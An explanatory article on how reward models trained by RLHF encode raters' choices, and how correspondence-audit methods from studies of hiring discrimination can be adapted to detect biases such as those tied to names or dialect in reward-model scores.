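# Inferring the hidden values of human feedback providers from the reward models trained on them

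## How do raters' judgments become a reward model's scores?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Raters, many of them paid contractors, choose between responses. Developers train the reward model on those choices, then use its scores to shape how chatbots behave. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because a reward model condenses thousands of raters' choices, its scores may reflect what they value, including leanings they would never state in a questionnaire. Recovering those leanings from the scores is a measurement problem, similar to the one social scientists face when they send employers fictitious job applications to detect discrimination. Whether it can be done depends first on where the scores come from.

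### Collecting the choices

OpenAI set the pattern for collecting raters' judgments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking four responses produces six preference pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which one the rater preferred. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. To save money, the company had only one contractor label most comparisons. When contractors judged the same material, they agreed about 73% of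 the time.

In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team still usually collected one label per comparison because it wanted more comparisons.

Raters comparing two responses often indicate how strongly they prefer one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual format as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that allowed no ties. Before training, developers usually keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so a rater who slightly preferred A produces the same training data as one who found B useless.

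Some datasets have no human raters. According to the same textbook, strong language models produced the labels in most of the popular datasets for one common family of training methods. Scores learned from these labels may reveal something about the labelling model, but inferring anything about people requires labels from people.

### From pairs to scores

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a number instead. The rest of the network started with what it had already learned. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that this earlier learning still affects the finished reward model's scores.

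To turn choices into numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score, gives the form that reward models use for a prompt $x$ and two responses:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

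Suppose A scores 0.4 more than B. Since $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.49, the odds are 1.49 to 1 in A's favour, and A's chance is 1.49/2.49, or about 60%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training looks for the scores that would have made the recorded labels most probable. The penalty for a single pair, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

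and the training algorithm adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the dataset. At a gap of 0.4 the loss is 0.51 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 0.91 if the rater chose the other. Each label pushes the gap in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability that the model assigned to the opposite choice: 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. If 60% of the labels favour A and 40% favour B, the pushes cancel at a gap of about 0.4, because 0.6 × 0.40 equals 0.4 × 0.60. This is how a frequency among raters becomes a distance between scores.

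In real data, most pairs have only one label, so the frequency of choice for a single pair can't be observed, and the network has to generalise across pairs with similar internal representations. The resulting probabilities can also be too confident, so *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated open preference models on half of each dataset. In an overconfident model, a gap of 0.4, which implies a rate of choice of about 60%, would correspond to a real rate somewhat closer to 50%.

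### Why a single score means nothing

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the gap at 0.4 and the chance at 60%. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that comparisons determine a set of scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, only if they connect all the items. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so they never compare an answer about taxes with a poem written for a different prompt. The scores for each prompt therefore have their own arbitrary constant.

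*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that adding any function of the prompt alone, $f(x)$, to a reward function $r(x,y)$ does not change the choices it implies. The new function is $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, and $f(x)$ cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. The raters' labels therefore cannot favour one function over the other, so developers choose between them by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

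So a score of 3 for the tax answer and 1 for the poem is not evidence that raters liked the tax answer more. Likewise, if a researcher holds a response fixed and changes the prompt, for instance by giving the user a different name, the change in score includes a change in $f(x)$, which the labels did not constrain. A researcher can draw conclusions about raters' choices only from the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt.

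The main uses of a reward model mostly stay within this limit. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant does not change the best solution to that problem either. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several responses to one prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling instead fine-tunes the chatbot on the highest-scoring responses. One variant picks the highest scores across all prompts at once, so the arbitrary constants do affect the selection. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also lists the curation of synthetic training data as a use. Through these uses, whatever raters put into the scores, knowingly or not, can affect chatbots' responses and training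 data.

### The chain from value to score

In reinforcement learning, "value" means an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral principle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that papers do not always distinguish the two. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, criticizes developers for using "value" as a "weasel word" to present narrow service goals as universal human values.

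For measuring raters, we can define a rater's value simply as her tendency, other things equal, to pick responses that have a certain feature. The value is a bias when the task gives no reason to weigh that feature. It is implicit when she does not report it, whether because she is unaware of it, would deny it, or was never asked. Her stated opinions are a separate kind of evidence and can conflict with her choices. A tendency in her choices also doesn't prove that she endorses it. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that choice and preference are different.

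Suppose a rater trusts advice less when it comes in a regional dialect, and this affects her judgment when she compares two responses. Her judgment is recorded as a label in a dataset, and developers train a reward model on that dataset. Years later, a researcher writes a probe, a set of inputs designed to reveal what raises or lowers the model's scores, and finds that the model scores an answer in dialect 0.4 below the same answer in standard English. To conclude anything about the rater, the researcher has to reason back through every step, and other factors can influence the result at each one.

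**From value to judgment.** Raters' judgments depend on their instructions as well as their values. InstructGPT tended to hedge even when a question had a clear answer, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that this came partly from their instructions to reward epistemic humility. If so, a probe of that reward model might well find a preference for hedging that was OpenAI's rather than the raters'. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater: she may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or decide on her own authority. In the first role, her label is a guess at the designers' values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose raters were told to follow their own opinions instead of a rubric. Even then, a judgment may come from habit rather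 than a considered preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can represent a default liking for familiar formats, and that choices cannot separate reward, attention and defaults without further assumptions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels may express no opinion at all.

The rating interface affects how a judgment becomes a label. If the scale has no option for a tie, a rater who sees no difference must still state a preference. Misclicks also look like any other label.

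**From label to dataset.** Developers choose the raters, the prompts and the responses. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, so the rater pool (everyone whose judgments went into the dataset) resembled the researchers from the start. If no pair of responses included one in dialect and one in the standard language, the dataset contains no direct evidence of the rater's distrust of dialect. Developers may also merge several people's labels into one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the major public datasets they examine have either a single rater per item or one consensus label.

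**From dataset to trained model.** A reward model can inherit biases from its base model. It can also fail to separate features that often occur together in the data. For example, if the answers written in dialect happened to be less accurate, the model could learn to score dialect lower even though the raters cared only about accuracy.

**From trained model to probe score.** The wording of the probe also affects the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (words, fragments of words and symbols) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores were sensitive to how the question was framed, and the models overvalued frequent tokens.

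### Why question the model instead of the people?

Researchers usually can't bypass these links by asking the raters directly. Chalkidis surveyed the public documentation for six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers said a fair amount about the format of the labelling task but little about the raters' backgrounds or how they were selected and trained. Xu and colleagues, citing this work, say that reports on major models virtually stopped covering the subject after 2022. Researchers who do publish data often promise raters anonymity. The dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* drew on 3,603 raters in five countries, and its collectors aimed to make the data untraceable to any of them.

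The labels are often missing as well. Contracts with data vendors frequently forbid their release. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. But a reward model may be available for download even when the labels and information about the raters are not.

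A reward model can also judge far more answers than any panel of people could. The median rater in the five-country dataset made 67 comparisons, while the one-word search covered about 256,000 possible answers for each model built on Google's Gemma. A researcher can repeat that search overnight with a new question. A researcher can also run thousands of comparisons between texts that differ in a single word, without the risk that raters will guess the purpose of the study.

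This reach is also the main danger, because the network returns a number for every one of those one-word answers, though almost none of them resembles anything a rater compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such a model supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Beyond them, the score is an extrapolation, and nothing in the output indicates this.

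Christian and colleagues found very low scores for some words that name groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". They suggest that training against harmful responses may be the cause. If raters consistently rejected hateful text, and that text often named these groups, the network could have learned to give low scores to the names themselves. Raters who objected to prejudice could therefore have produced the same low scores as prejudiced raters.

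## What does a correspondence audit measure, and what does it leave open?

Economists who study hiring have long faced an ambiguity like the one in those low scores for the names of groups. In the late 1990s, Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be unemployed, and those with jobs earned nearly 25% less. Employers' prejudice could explain these gaps, but so could differences between applicants that employers notice and surveys miss. In a correspondence audit, researchers get around this problem by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and counting the replies.

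Earlier audits sent pairs of actors to real interviews. No two actors are identical, however, and they usually knew what the study was for. In one set of audits, the trainers told the actors about "the pervasive problem of discrimination", which could have affected how they behaved in front of employers. Correspondence audits use paper applications instead, which can be identical apart from the name, and there are no actors whose expectations could affect the result.

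### Two experiments

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known correspondence audit in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, and described it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each résumé for use in the other city by substituting local schools and employers. They sorted the résumés into a better and a worse group, then widened the difference by adding honours, language skills or extra work experience to the better ones.

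To choose names, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of a person with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not recognise as such.

For most job advertisements, the researchers picked two better and two worse résumés that suited the job. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Every application listed a phone number with a voice mailbox. The researchers answered more than 1,300 advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés and recorded which résumés led to an interview invitation.

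Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. White names received 50% more callbacks. Having a white name increased callbacks as much as having eight additional years of experience did.

These are averages, and most individual employers revealed nothing about whether they discriminated, because 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. White applicants received more callbacks than Black applicants for 8.4% of the advertisements and fewer for 3.5%. With only four résumés per advertisement, an employer who called only Emily might have ignored the names and preferred her résumé.

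*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a much larger audit, designed to find out which companies were responsible for the gap. The team chose 108 Fortune 500 employers and aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, for a total of 83,643 applications.

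Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. The proportional gap, 9%, is much smaller than the one in Boston and Chicago, partly because these employers contacted far more applicants overall. The paper also suggests that very large companies may be less biased than others.

The gap varied widely between companies. After the researchers subtracted the variation they expected from sampling error, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers could name 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants while expecting at most 5% of those findings, or about one company, to be wrong.

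On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies because some favoured men and others favoured women. Strong preferences in opposite directions can therefore average to zero, and the same might happen in a reward model trained on raters who are divided.

### What random assignment adds

Researchers could have sent each application under either name, and the effect of the name is the difference between the replies the two versions would have received. They can observe only one of these replies, because an employer who has read a résumé under Emily's name cannot then read it for the first time under Lakisha's.

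Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average of these differences. A random draw decides which name goes on which résumé, so the two sets of résumés have the same expected education, experience and addresses, and the same expected values of anything the researchers did not record. If employers ignored names, the callback rates of the two sets would differ only by chance, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the names. Survey data cannot support this conclusion because a real applicant's race may be correlated with many things the survey left out.

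A correspondence audit measures the average effect of a signal, such as an applicant's name, on the decision-makers in the sample. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their study doesn't directly measure the effect of race, because they assigned names. Some employers may not notice a name or associate it with any race, and Black Americans with distinctive names may not be typical of Black Americans.

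### What else does a name convey?

If the name Lakisha suggests both that an applicant is Black and that she grew up poor, an employer could be reacting to either. Researchers can attribute the gap to race alone only if they have information equivalence, which means that a signal changes beliefs about the intended trait and about nothing else relevant.

*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) showed that race and class are hard to separate in names. Gaddis asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with various names and compared their answers with birth records from New York. DaQuan and Jabari are about equally distinctively Black names, since around 92% of the children with either name have Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Across all the Black names tested, respondents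 recognised those typical of the least-educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, and those typical of the most-educated mothers only 59.5% of the time.

Researchers therefore face a trade-off. The names that people most reliably recognise as Black tend to belong to children of less educated mothers, while names without this association signal race more weakly. The choice of names can affect the result. Gaddis describes three audits with similar questions that were conducted at around the same time but reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. The one that found none had signalled race only through surnames, combined with generic or white first names.

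Employers act on what they imagine about the person behind a name, which birth records don't show. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) therefore measured perceptions in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. An earlier study of perceived social class, by Landgrave and Weller, had covered only 12 names, all male. Crabtree and colleagues collected more than 150,000 judgments of 1,000 names. Respondents guessed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and they placed Hispanic names lower still. Even when told the person's education, respondents still placed Black names in a lower class, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of an Ivy League university.

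None of this proves that assumptions about class caused the gap in callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested that explanation by comparing names within each race and sex. If employers were reacting to class, names typical of better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was slightly negative in all four groups. Kline and colleagues also found no detectable differences in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex.

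The first of these tests was weak because it had only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name. Both tests would also miss the effect of class if employers assumed that every applicant with a Black name was poor. Employers would then treat Kenya and Latonya equally, whatever their mothers' real education, even if assumptions about class caused the entire gap between Black and white names.

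Stating the applicant's class outright may not fix this. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that recipients of an audit email see the sender's name before they decide whether to open the message, and see everything else afterwards. Anyone who ignores the email because of the name never learns the applicant's class, which was supposed to correct their assumptions.

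### Distaste or a guess about averages?

Even if a name signaled only race, employers might react to it for different reasons. In taste-based discrimination, the employer, the staff or the customers dislike dealing with members of a group, and the employer gives up some productivity to avoid them. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses race to guess at qualities that the résumé doesn't show, without feeling any such dislike.

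Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), shows why an audit can't separate the two. If employers responded in direct proportion to an applicant's expected productivity, for example by setting a wage, the average gap between a Black and a white applicant with identical résumés would be

$$\text{gap} = \gamma + (m_B - m_W)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the employer's penalty for a Black applicant believed to be equally productive, and $m_B$ and $m_W$ are the average unseen productivity that the employer assumes for Black and white applicants. An employer who dislikes Black applicants might have $\gamma = -0.2$ and assume equal averages. Another might have $\gamma = 0$ and assume that Black applicants are 0.2 less productive on average. The gap is −0.2 in both cases. US law forbids both kinds of discrimination, so the distinction matters less to a court than to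 someone who wants to know what employers think.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used the rest of their results to look for the cause of the gap. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. If employers used race to guess at missing information, better résumés should have helped Black applicants more, because they left less to guess. The result also fits poorly with theories of employer distaste, because employers give up more when they reject a highly qualified applicant. The gap was similar across occupations, but it should have been larger in jobs with more personal contact if the distaste came from customers or colleagues.

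"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" suggests that recruiters with many résumés to read might stop reading when they see a Black name. That would explain why good credentials helped those applicants so little. But this reading habit could come from dislike of Black applicants or from a belief about them.

Kline and colleagues found more support for distaste. Racial gaps were larger in industries where jobs involve more social interaction, as one would expect if customers were prejudiced. They were smaller at more profitable companies, which fits the economist Gary Becker's theory that prejudice costs employers money. But nobody randomly assigned companies to industries or levels of profit, so these correlations are much weaker evidence than the gap itself.

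### Which effect of race?

The phrase "the effect of race" can also mean different quantities. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) uses the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The file gives the person's race and the neighbourhood of the arrest. A researcher could compare a Black and a white person arrested in the same neighbourhood, or a Black and a white person each arrested in the kind of neighbourhood where people of their race are more often arrested.

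Leavitt calls the first quantity the all-else-equal effect and the second the all-else-within-race effect. Let $y(r,v)$ be the average decision for a person of race $r$ (1 for Black, 0 for white) with other features $v$. The two effects are

$$\text{AEE} = \sum_v \big[y(1,v) - y(0,v)\big]\,\rho(v), \qquad \text{AEWR} = \sum_v y(1,v)\,q_1(v) - \sum_v y(0,v)\,q_0(v)$$

The all-else-equal effect weights the other features by the same distribution, $\rho$, for both races, while the within-race effect uses a separate distribution for each race, $q_1$ or $q_0$.

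Suppose prosecutors charge 60% of the people arrested in a poor neighbourhood and 40% of those arrested in a rich one, whatever their race. If 80% of Black arrests and 30% of white arrests take place in the poor neighbourhood, prosecutors charge 56% of Black arrestees and 46% of white ones. The all-else-equal effect is then zero, while the within-race effect is 10 points.

Leavitt argues that whether these prosecutors discriminate by race or only by neighbourhood depends on what a racial category is. If being Black means only belonging to a group defined by descent, the all-else-equal effect captures the whole effect of race. If the category also includes the circumstances that tend to go with membership, holding them fixed removes part of what the researcher set out to study. Both effects are causal, and the same randomised experiment can estimate either. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment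 on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed a preference for Hispanic candidates by the within-race measure but no detectable preference by the all-else-equal measure.

When a name is the only cue, the researcher can't choose between these effects, because readers infer the neighbourhood, schooling and income from their own associations with the name. Crabtree and colleagues treat such associations as a threat to the experiment's validity. For Leavitt, they may be part of the effect of interest, since a name works as a racial cue partly by evoking a whole set of assumptions.

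The two positions suit different questions. An audit needs information equivalence to show whether employers react to race apart from class, but not to show whether job seekers called Lakisha get fewer interviews. Asking what a rater values is a question of the first kind, because a value here means a tendency to prefer some feature when other things are equal.

### Equal averages, unequal spreads

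In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a problem that remains even if a name signals only race and employers have no distaste for either group and consider both equally productive on average. Neumark formalizes the argument.

An employer looks at the quality visible in a résumé, allows for the quality that the résumé doesn't show, and calls the applicant if the total clears a bar. Suppose the unseen part has an average of zero and a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in both groups. The groups differ only in their spread, or standard deviation, $s$. If the résumé leaves an applicant one unit below the bar, the unseen part has to make up at least one unit, and the chance of a callback is

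$$P(\text{callback}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a spread of 1, the chance is $1 - \Phi(1)$, or about 16%. With a spread of 1.5, it is $1 - \Phi(0.67)$, or about 25%. The employer has applied the same bar to two groups with the same average, and an audit would report a gap of nine points.

The gap arises because only unusually good applicants meet a high hiring standard, and a more varied group has more of them. The more varied group also has more unusually bad applicants, so it is at a disadvantage when the résumés are strong enough that a typical applicant meets the standard.

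| Résumé quality | Callbacks, spread of 1 | Callbacks, spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 25% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the bar | 84% | 75% |

The same mechanism can hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer in the first row takes half a unit off the quality of every applicant from the more varied group. These applicants now have to make up 1.5 units with a spread of 1.5, so their chance of a callback is $1 - \Phi(1)$, or 16%. Both groups then receive callbacks at the same rate, so the audit detects no discrimination.

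Neumark suggests that employers may guess at the qualities a résumé leaves out, and that their guesses may vary more for the more varied group. Without such guesses, employers who read the same résumé and knew only the averages and spreads would all make the same decision. When he simulated audits with the spreads used above and no discrimination, a standard analysis still found discrimination against one group when the résumés were weak and against the other when they were strong.

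The difficulty arises because the bar turns a continuous judgment into a yes or no. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler when the outcome is continuous, such as a price quote. A reward model's score is also continuous.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to vary the applicants' qualifications as well as their names. A better résumé raises an applicant's chance of a callback, but by less in a group with a wider spread of unseen qualities, because those qualities play a larger part in the outcome. Comparing how strongly the two groups' callbacks respond to qualifications therefore gives the ratio of their spreads.

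In symbols, let $X$ be the résumé's quality, $\beta$ its effect on perceived productivity and $c$ the bar. If the spread for white applicants is set to 1 and the spread for Black applicants is $s$, the callback rates are

$$P_W = \Phi(\beta X - c), \qquad P_B = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta X + \gamma - c}{s}\right)$$

The effect of qualifications is $\beta$ in the first formula and $\beta/s$ in the second, so dividing the first by the second gives $s$. Once $s$ is known, the data also determine the penalty $\gamma$.

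If the more varied group in the first row of the table is the Black applicants, and the audit sends a second set of résumés that are half a unit better, callbacks rise from 16% to 31% in the less varied group and from 25% to 37% in the more varied one. On the scale of the bell curve, the first group moves from −1 to −0.5 and the second from −0.67 to −0.33. The first move is 1.5 times as large as the second, which is the ratio of the spreads. Multiplying the second group's starting point of −0.67 by 1.5 gives −1, the same as the first group's, so the penalty is zero.

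In the example with hidden discrimination, callbacks in the more varied group would rise from 16% to 25%, or from −1 to −0.67. The ratio is again 1.5, but the corrected starting point is now −1.5. This is half a unit below the other group's, which is the size of the penalty that was not visible in the equal callback rates.

This works only if employers judge applicants against a threshold and the unseen qualities follow a known distribution, here the normal distribution. Most importantly, a qualification must add the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. If employers give Black applicants less credit for the same degree, researchers will mistake this for a wider spread of unseen qualities among Black applicants. With several qualifications, researchers can partly test this last assumption, because a difference in spread should shrink the effects of all the qualifications by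 the same factor.

Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, where better résumés had helped Black applicants less than white applicants. He estimated that the spread was 15% to 37% wider for Black applicants, although the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated penalty for race rose from 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, which suggests that the original audit understated discrimination. But if recruiters stopped reading when they saw a Black name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested, better credentials helped less because those recruiters never saw them, and the correction's central assumption fails. In Neumark's simulations of one such failure, the correction still got the direction of discrimination right but not its size.

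In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2016) applied the correction to ten audits that had varied applicants' qualifications. The results of the four housing studies held up. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

That seriously challenges the near-unanimous findings of discrimination in hiring, but a loss of significance doesn't show that employers treat people equally. The correction has to estimate the spread as well as the penalty, which makes the estimate of the penalty less precise. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the margin of error on the penalty became about six times as large. Some of the estimates may have lost significance only because they became too imprecise.

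### Treatment and motive

If names were assigned at random and employers called Emily more often than Lakisha, the names still changed the employers' decisions, however widely unseen qualities varied. The critique applies to the inference that this difference in treatment reflects a penalty for race.

Neumark gives two reasons for caring about the penalty. First, as far as he knows, the legal literature does not regard different treatment based on assumptions about spread as discrimination. Second, such treatment depends on which résumés the researchers sent, as the reversal in the table shows, so the gap may not carry over to real applicants with a wider range of qualifications, whereas a penalty for race would. Still, an applicant can lose an interview because of her name in either case, and Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated".

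A correspondence audit gives evidence of how a group of decision-makers treated a signal at one stage of a decision, which in these experiments was the first contact. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not determine how many callbacks would have led to jobs, or what would have happened to people who found work through friends instead of newspaper advertisements. Kline and colleagues add that an audit can miss biases that appear only later in hiring or that affect only applicants who are more or less qualified than those in the audit.

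When the decision-maker is an organisation, the audit also leaves open who inside it is responsible. Kline and colleagues identified companies that consistently contacted fewer Black applicants across many counties, but could not tell whether the cause was an official hiring practice or the implicit biases of the employees who read the applications.

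## How can a correspondence audit be adapted to a reward model?

To audit a reward model, a researcher writes two versions of a text that differ in one signal and compares the scores the model gives them. The model replaces the employer in a hiring audit, and the score replaces the callback. Much of the hiring audit's design carries over and some of its difficulties disappear, but new ones arise because the decision-maker is now a function that developers fitted to other people's choices.

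### What becomes easier and what becomes harder

Unlike an employer, a reward model has no memory of earlier inputs, so a researcher can score the same text once with the name Emily and once with the name Lakisha and measure the difference directly. If every text appears with every name, the researcher doesn't need to assign names at random to balance the groups.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited five language models on fictitious job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases. In a side test of different instructions, they did not fully cross names with job applications, and their schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker ones. Black names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

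Trials also cost very little. Lo's audit of housing recommendations, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), made 9,945 calls to commercial language models for $57. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows the design of Kline and colleagues' study of large employers and compares 24,024 matched pairs of candidates.

Another advantage is that a standard reward model scores one response at a time, so the other versions can't affect its score. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed language models four applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases.

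Auditing one reward model is like auditing one company, even if the audit collects a hundred thousand scores. Kline and colleagues audited 108 companies, so they could estimate how much the companies differed. A reward model's scores might have changed if the developers had trained it from a different random starting point, or on different labels from the same raters. Estimating how much they would change requires additional trained models.

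A reward model's score can also change in response to a signal for reasons that wouldn't apply to an employer. For example, a name might lower the score because it was rare in the base model's training text, even if no rater ever objected to it. Several of the controls below are meant to rule out such explanations.

### Choosing the trait and placing the signal

The researcher starts with a trait that the task gives raters no reason to weigh, because a preference counts as a bias only in that case. It also helps to set a limit in advance below which an effect is too small to matter. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) set this limit at 0.10 standard deviations before testing eight language models with Chilean surnames. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than the limit. Without this test, a null result could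 mean either that the model ignores the trait or that the audit was too small to detect its effect.

An auditor can put the signal in the response, for example by writing the same advice in dialect and in standard English, or by recommending Lakisha rather than Emily for a promotion. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the difference between their scores is meaningful.

Alternatively, the signal can identify the person who asks. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) takes this approach with language models, using Chilean names for the user. With a reward model, changing the prompt also changes the arbitrary constant in the score, so the researcher needs two responses, A and B, under each name. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap between them:

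$$D = \big[r(x_L,A) - r(x_L,B)\big] - \big[r(x_E,A) - r(x_E,B)\big]$$

Here $x_L$ and $x_E$ are the same prompt with Lakisha's and Emily's names. Suppose A answers a legal question in detail, while B only advises the user to see a lawyer. They score 2.0 and 1.2 under Emily's name, and 3.1 and 2.8 under Lakisha's. The higher scores for Lakisha mean nothing, but the detailed answer's advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so $D$ is −0.5. The model predicts that raters prefer the detailed answer 69% of the time for Emily and 57% for Lakisha.

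Putting the signal of group identity in the response tests whether raters disfavour a way of speaking or a person being discussed, while putting it in the prompt tests whether they favour giving different users different help.

### Writing matched texts

Swapping a name changes a word or two, but changing dialect or tone requires rewriting the whole response, which can alter other features.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem with a feature that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each of them so that it didn't. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. A researcher who compared these two scores would conclude that the reward model penalises opening vowels.

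Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite that removes the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ is a rewrite that restores it. The second rewrite of the film review also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole set of reviews, this method's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite drifted further from the truth. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

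The method works if rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. An audit of dialect could easily violate the first condition. If GPT-4o makes a text chattier when adding dialect and more formal when removing it, the two rewrites will still differ in formality.

### Placebo edits

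Even a perfectly controlled edit may lower the score just because it is unusual. To measure this, the researcher makes a placebo edit, replacing the same words with others that are equally long and unusual but unrelated to the trait. The effect of signaling the trait is the score change from the original edit minus the change from the placebo.

Abdullah X tested whether language models favour people with elite Chilean surnames. Elite surnames also tend to be rarer, so the study included rare surnames with no particular status. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored the same applicants lower when they had a surname of any kind, by an average of 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An audit that compared elite surnames only with anonymous applications would have reported a penalty for high status.

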